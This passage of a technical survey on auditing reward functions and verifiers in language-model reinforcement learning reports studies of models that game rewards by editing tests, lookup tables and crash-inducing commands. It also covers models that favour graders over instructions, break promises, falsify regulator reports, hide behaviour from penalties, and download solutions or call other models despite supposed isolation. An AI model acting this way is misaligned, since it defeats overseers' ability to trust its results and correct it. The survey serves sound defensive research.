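| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promises 87 per cent of the time, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. Its behaviour changed when it learned from the documents that graders reward honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. In one chain of thought from the other condition, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

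To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measured preference matched the training for all three. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured graders over users on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for graders. This version still favoured graders less than the original model did, so changes in the gap between the two preferences seem more trustworthy than its sign.

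They also tested two models that Redwood Research trained with rewards from unit tests, which the models learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly.

The study covers one production run and mostly short programming tasks. It doesn't measure the released version of o3, which had further training. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

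The results also don't settle Turner's question, which is about models that value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

### When the same reward teaches different lessons

Reward hacking can affect behaviour on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study of models that learned to hack rewards in the company's production coding environments. Those models also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the hacks, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

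The wording of the training task can change how far the misbehaviour spreads. If a prompt forbids editing the tests and the model edits them anyway, a reward of 1 reinforces a completion that disobeys its instructions. If the prompt allows the edit, the same completion earns the same reward but is obedient, so a record of rewards without the prompts would not show the difference. Writing prompts that permit the hack is called *inoculation prompting*. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's study among those showing that it can partly limit the spread, but they note that the model may still generalise badly.

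Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. They used programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as a command that ends the program before the tests run. The models learned to hack in most set-ups, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65 per cent of attempts at a test about framing a colleague, but in only 4 per cent at one about disrupting monitoring. In a second run with a different random seed, the rates were 39 and 10 per cent.

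Some of this misbehaviour may not have come from reward hacking. The researchers had first trained some models on documents describing the hacks, and in two of the four this raised misalignment scores before any reinforcement learning. A comparison version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained without loopholes, also became slightly more prone to misbehaviour.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that it ran some of Anthropic's tests on models from the o3 run and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful reward hacking was very rare in that run, so the result is weak evidence on whether hacking leads to other misaligned behaviour. The grader gap grew in the same run even though successful hacking was rare, so looking for exploitable false positives in the rewards would probably not have revealed that change.

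Even correct rewards can make a model more likely to hack. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues had a model write completions in one context and trained it on them in another. The model became more likely to hack, although they had labelled every outcome correctly. Half the reasoning traces included a reference to a test case, and 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass the tests. A completion can contain both a correct solution and reasoning about how to satisfy a test, and training on it can reinforce both.

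### Separating the possible goals

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for being caught lying. As with Google's shortcut penalty, training may teach the model to hide the behavior, and a developer can't tell whether it did by reading the penalty's code. The developer would need to test the model in situations where it has reason to think nobody will detect a lie.

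After o3's later training, OpenAI similarly could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Misbehaviour on the report-falsification test fell from 95.2 per cent of attempts at the end of the capabilities run to 0.7 per cent in the released version, while the share of attempts with explicit reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent.

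Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that is missing from its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found an internal representation of graders in Claude Fable 5. Steering the model away from that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

Tracing the reward shows what training encouraged, but developers need separate tests to find out what the model learned. In the goblin inquiry, for example, OpenAI had to measure responses without the "Nerdy" prompt to see that the habit had spread. Tracing can also help developers choose tests, because it shows which goals would have earned the same reward. Someone who knew that the coin was always at the end of the level would know to test the model with the coin somewhere else.

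## Checks to run before and during training

A developer can find many scoring faults by scoring a few completions that clearly deserve full reward and a few that clearly deserve none. Several projects from 2026 do this for every task before training starts. Checking has to continue during training, because the policy starts producing completions that nobody thought to test.

### Before training

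The 2021 checks on how a reward ranks outcomes come first because they need no completions. The next six steps test the scorer.

| Step | What to check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution earns full reward | Impossible tasks, crashing scorers | Wrong answers that pass, other right answers that fail |
| 2 | Empty, constant and do-nothing completions earn nothing | Reward for no work | Wrong answers that take some work |
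| 3 | Equivalent correct answers earn full reward | Narrow formats, tests tied to one solution | Forms of answer that nobody tried |
| 4 | Scoring the same completion again gives the same result | Unstable judges, timeouts | Mistakes that recur every time |
| 5 | A capable model tries to earn reward without doing the task | Exploitable false positives | Exploits that this attacker did not find |
| 6 | A list shows what the scorer reads and what the policy can read or change | Leaked answers, editable tests | Faults in the criterion itself |

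**Reference and empty completions.** The first two steps are both needed, because a scorer that always returned 1 would pass the first, and one that crashed and always returned 0 would pass the second. *Anchor* (2026), a generator of tasks in the business software Odoo, ran both checks on 300 tasks. On every task, the reference solution earned full reward and doing nothing earned zero. *TRON* (2026), a collection of visual reasoning tasks, tests each verifier with one right answer and one fixed wrong answer. This catches a verifier that accepts any text, but not one that accepts plausible mistakes.

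Half-finished work is a harder test for a success check. In *RoMA* (2026), a system that generates simulated tasks for robots, each check must reject the starting position, accept the finished goal and reject counterexamples such as a partly completed job. Of the reports from this test, 12.9 per cent flagged a faulty check, and such reports led to revisions in 20.1 per cent of environments (an environment is a set of tasks plus the software in which the policy acts). About one in seven accepted environments still had no counterexample.

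Impossible tasks can be very common in generated environments. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites that language models had written for training web agents. Faults such as broken links and missing buttons left only 48.6 per cent of the tasks feasible. Automated checks and repairs raised this to 94.8 per cent.

**Constant and trivial answers.** In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. In 16 of these, they fixed scorers that gave too much credit for a constant or equally trivial answer. One task was to write a graphics driver, and reporting failure was the expected result in 93 per cent of the visible cases for one function. The three best attempts scored 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80 per cent of each score came from always reporting failure.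 The best genuine driver scored 0.37.

Random guesses need a test of their own. One cryptography scorer asked the policy to sort inputs into valid and invalid, and multiplied its accuracy on the two kinds. The last column shows a remedy, which adds the two accuracies and subtracts 1:

| Strategy | Accuracy on valid inputs | Accuracy on invalid inputs | Product | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
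| Always answer "valid" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |

Zarov and colleagues calculated that a coin-tossing program would have scored about 12,200 under the product rule, eight times the score of a partial reference solution. The remedy is to calculate J, the same quantity that determined the direction of training under random errors, on the policy's answers.

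How much a trivial policy may earn is a matter of judgement. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of office and customer-service tasks, sets the limit at 25 per cent of tasks for agents that read nothing. On its support tasks, an agent that always gave the most common answer solved 13 per cent. Training could push a policy that starts out solving 5 per cent legitimately towards that strategy, so it makes more sense to compare the trivial score with the policy's starting score than with a fixed limit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games, has a much stricter rule that random play for up to a million steps must not beat any level outside the tutorials.

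A task may also begin with a program that partly works, so that changing nothing earns partial credit. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, generated tasks from scientific software, such as repairing a fault planted in an ocean model. They subtract the faulty program's score f from the repaired program's score r:

```
reward = max(0, (r − f) / (1 − f))
```

If the faulty program scores 0.6, leaving it alone earns 0 and raising its score to 0.8 earns 0.5.

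A developer can test an answer checker by rewriting the reference answer without changing its meaning and seeing whether the checker still accepts it. Scientific programs need a different approach because two correct runs may give slightly different numbers. Geng and colleagues rerun the correct code with slightly different starting conditions and, where possible, compile it in another legitimate way. An expert then uses the observed differences to set the tolerance. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate alternative may still disagree with the reference.

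Scoring each completion twice helps to estimate random error. If a judge has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the wrong verdict on each call, two calls disagree on about 9.5 per cent of completions, almost twice the error rate. Scoring twice doesn't reveal mistakes the judge makes every time. Some unstable scores come from crashes and time limits, and Zarov and colleagues warn against recording these as a score of 0. Such failures tend to follow particular behaviours, so scoring them 0 would discourage those behaviours during training.

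A developer can start by testing the scoring function against known ways to cheat. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes scripted cheating solutions, all of which must score 0. One moves every program from a leaked security key to a new key and checks each program, but leaves the leaked key active. Others edit the tests or falsely report that the tests passed.

A capable model can look for cheats that nobody has scripted, and running it more than once can find more of them. In Rajan's audit, three runs of the stronger attacker found hacks on 28, 29 and 28 of 49 tasks, and together they covered 35. As with execution against the gold patch, someone has to confirm that each passing attack is really an incorrect solution.

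**Inputs and access.** The last step is to add everything the policy can see or alter to the register of reward components. In Zarov and colleagues' environments, the agents had administrator rights and could rewrite almost any file in their workspace, including the tools that ran their commands. So the researchers kept reference answers outside the workspace, brought in hidden tests only at grading time, and checked from outside whether files had changed.

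*Anchor* shows how to score a task when the policy has to edit a field that affects the score. Its agents enter the prices on purchase orders and are rewarded for spending little. A scorer that added up the entered prices would reward an agent for typing small numbers, so *Anchor*'s scorer calculates the cost from the vendors' offers.

### The network isolation that was not in force

The list of access rights has to match the system that actually runs. Geng and colleagues had declared that agents attempting their tasks had no network access. That mattered because the tasks come from public software, so an agent with network access could download the correct code.

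A later inspection of the records of 5,314 attempts found 455 commands aimed at the original software's online sources. It confirmed 21 successful downloads, and the scorer had marked 13 of those attempts as solved. Nineteen set-up scripts had changed the network setting to public, so the task files did not match the containers (isolated workspaces) the agents had run in.

If the 21 downloads came from 21 different attempts, a random sample of 100 attempts would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them, so it was worth searching every record.

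Geng and colleagues replaced the setting with a list of allowed connections, enforced on the running container, and voided the attempts with confirmed downloads. Models could still get outside help in other ways. Gemini's own search tools, which run on Google's servers, returned substantial content on 71 of 85 benchmark tasks, and one attempt retrieved an exact copy of a source file. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a key to a service that offers many models, and used it to call other models on 20 tasks, 13 of which it solved. Correcting this lowered its score on the sample from 0.365 to 0.294.

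These were attempts to measure difficulty and compare models, not training runs. In training, a successful download would have earned the same reward as an honest repair.

### What a low error rate can hide

Even a scorer that rarely accepts wrong answers can reward many of them if right answers are scarce. Let q be the share of completions that are right, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. Then:

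```
wrong share of rewarded completions = a(1 − q) / [a(1 − q) + (1 − b)q]
```

The table uses 10,000 completions, with a = 1 per cent and b = 0.

| Share of completions that are right | Right and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Wrong share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 98 | 33% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

The problem is worst on hard questions, and GRPO gives extra weight to questions the policy rarely gets right. A third is also dangerously high, slightly above the 30 per cent at which correctness eventually fell in the simulation by Moya and colleagues.

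If a developer scores 300 wrong completions and none passes, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below about 1 per cent. With a true rate of a, the chance of no passes is (1 − a)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when a is 0.99 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of completions gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

At a 2 per cent success rate, however, a third of the rewards could still be going to wrong answers despite this clean result. To show that the share is below 5 per cent, the developer would need to test about 2,800 wrong completions and find that none pass.

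The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles what the policy will write later. If a word that always earns the reward appears in one completion per 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 sampled completions contains it. An attacker can find such a word without waiting for it to appear by chance.

Measuring a scorer's false-negative rate requires a sample of correct answers. If the policy succeeds 2 per cent of the time, 300 random completions will include only about six correct ones, and even if the scorer accepts all six, its false-negative rate could be as high as 39 per cent. Reference solutions and rewrites of them are easier to obtain, but they may not resemble the policy's own correct answers.

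### During training

The policy's completions provide evidence that was not available beforehand.

| What to check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward component, and the reason for every zero | An easy component rising while correctness falls, timeouts that count as failures | A fault within one component |
| The top-scoring completions | Exploits that pay unusually well | Errors that earn ordinary scores |
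| Clusters at one exact score | Constant answers | Exploits that produce varied scores |
| Both error rates at the start and end | A scorer that gets worse as the policy changes | Rare errors, mistakes by the people labelling |
| An independent measure beside the reward | Reward rising without real improvement | Faults that both measures share |

When a reward combines several components, tracking each one separately can reveal problems that the total hides. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose reward was a weighted sum. Its scores for citing evidence, limiting cost and avoiding repeated searches improved while fewer of its answers were correct, yet the total looked healthy throughout. Verma fixed this by making the extra rewards depend on a measure of correctness.

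Developers should log how much each component contributes to the total reward, because the weight alone can be misleading. A component that ranges from 0 to 50 with a weight of 0.1 can add up to 5 points, while a correctness score that ranges from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1 can add at most 1.

The reason an attempt receives a zero also matters. Geng and colleagues initially gave zero to attempts that ran out of time or space, which discouraged long attempts. The policy wrote less in each turn, then ran out of turns more often and received more zeros. Mean reward in that run rose from 0.34 to 0.57 before falling to 0.08. When they kept unfinished attempts in the group's average but did not train on the tokens in those attempts, reward rose from 0.49 to 0.91. This comparison uses one run of each kind.

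In the Avalon-M1 audits, Zarov and colleagues checked between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts every one to three days. They looked for impossible records, such as an attempt with two final results, and counted attempts lost to crashes. They also searched for clusters of identical scores and for suspicious commands, such as those that read the grader's files, and examined the three best attempts in each environment. They confirmed each finding in the original logs before acting on it.

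In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter (a program that runs compiled code), 53 of 225 attempts scored exactly 28.74. An interpreter that prints "error" every time gets the same score, which was 75 per cent of the best honest result.

For the best attempts, the researchers rebuilt the submitted program from the agents' edits and checked what it did. One database server, supposedly written from scratch in Rust, just started another server written in Python. A supposed C compiler contained a table of answers that an agent had made by running an existing compiler on the public test programs. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. The scorer already retested submissions on versions of the test programs with renamed variables and different spacing, but the table ignored names and spacing and matched all 518 of them. Deeper changes, such as extra brackets,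 made the table fail 98.6 per cent of the time.

The researchers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. The table shows some common kinds of fault and two rarer ones. An environment can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| The policy could see the reference answer, the rubric or hidden test names | 60 |
| Crashes, limits and other failures ended attempts | 49 |
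| The scorer was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| Constant or trivial answers earned much of the score | 16 |
| The policy could recover the solution from files, project history or the network | 14 |
| Submissions contained tables of answers | 2 |

Many of these faults were first noticed in the policy's attempts rather than in code reviews. The counts do not measure how much the fixes improved the trained model.

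Auditing once is not enough, because a policy can find a new exploit after an old one is closed. After the researchers removed future fixes from the project history in one environment, 24 of 66 attempts downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. These attempts averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Gupta and Joshi describe a related pattern in policies that could overwrite their own evaluator. Early attempts to do so failed and the policies stopped trying, but they later succeeded. An audit during the period when they had stopped would have been falsely reassuring.

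Some fixes also blocked honest work or hid results from the policy, so the reference solution and equivalent answers need retesting after each change.

**Error rates on the policy's own outputs.** To measure both rates, a developer can label a random sample of accepted completions and another of rejected ones. Suppose the scorer accepts 3,000 of 10,000 completions, 10 per cent of the accepted sample is wrong and 5 per cent of the rejected sample is right. That implies 300 rewarded errors and 350 unrewarded right answers:

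```
false-positive rate = 300 / (300 + 6,650)   = 4.3%
false-negative rate = 350 / (350 + 2,700)   = 11.5%
```

The 10 per cent alone would overstate the first rate, and the 5 per cent alone would understate the second.

Repeating this measurement at the end of training shows whether the scorer still works on what the policy now writes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. This is a reason to repeat the measurement, but it doesn't show how fast a scorer gets worse, because the comparison was between different models rather than stages in one policy's training.

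**An independent measure.** The survey also describes a logic task in which the training reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, which a measurement taken only at the start would have missed. The test also needs enough questions to detect a drop. At near 50 per cent accuracy, a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so it cannot reliably detect a 2-point drop.

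Comparing two rewards by training with each requires repeated runs. Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs per reward:

```
n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²
```

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, assuming a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection. At σ = 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100. Less variable set-ups need far fewer runs, and five per test suite were enough for Zhang's comparison.

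### What to report

Studies often describe their scorers too briefly for anyone to reproduce the errors. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol based on their survey. Its main items are:

- The verifier's name, version and extraction settings, and separately the grader for the final evaluation.
- Both error rates, or J with a confidence interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The report should say whether the errors look random or follow a pattern, and give the results of attacks on any model that acts as a verifier.
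- An independent reward beside the training reward, results from several seeds, and both the final and the best saved version of the model.
- The chance of solving a problem in one attempt and in several attempts.
- Comparisons with random rewards and format-only rewards, using more than one model family and benchmarks newer than the model.
- Checked reference labels, along with the verifier's verdicts and code.

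Average accuracy can hide the loss of ability to solve some problems. In one experiment the survey cites, models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and gained it for only 0.7 per cent, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. The survey found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The protocol would make such results easier to compare, but it includes no guidance on which defence to choose.

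### What audits cost and when to spend less

Checks that a computer can run are often cheap, while careful repairs by people are not.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three rounds of attacks on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with comparisons against the gold patch | $14.36 in model calls |
| Comparing about 870 patches from SWE-smith's training data with the gold fix | $45.88 in model calls |
| 3,195 scored attempts to measure the difficulty of ScienceIDE tasks | About $703 |
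| Repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 404 hours of engineers' time |

The first, second and fourth rows come from Rajan, and the first two leave out the computing time for running the tests. The repair took about 33 minutes per task across the whole benchmark. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version and still found hacks in 23 of them.

Geng and colleagues saved money by testing each task once and repeating only the failures, up to three attempts. This took 2,722 attempts instead of the 4,845 needed to test every task three times. They have not measured how many unreliable tasks this method missed.

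Labels from people can cost much more. At ten minutes each, labelling 300 completions takes 50 hours, and labelling 2,800 takes about 470.

There is a good case for putting in less effort when the policy cannot exploit the errors, as with Zhang's leaky tests. Some random errors also do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that flipping every reward in up to 15 per cent of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run. But flipping just 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

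Developers can also focus repairs on the worst tests. Zhang's check of 16 solutions per exercise predicted which tests would reward wrong code, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code. For short programming exercises like these, focused repairs may be a better use of time than repairing every test.

A team that puts fewer resources into the verifier still needs some evidence that its errors are hard to exploit, such as failed attempts to exploit them and top-scoring completions that prove honest. That evidence may not carry over to a new starting model. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that the survey cites, six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which contained hacks. Two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.
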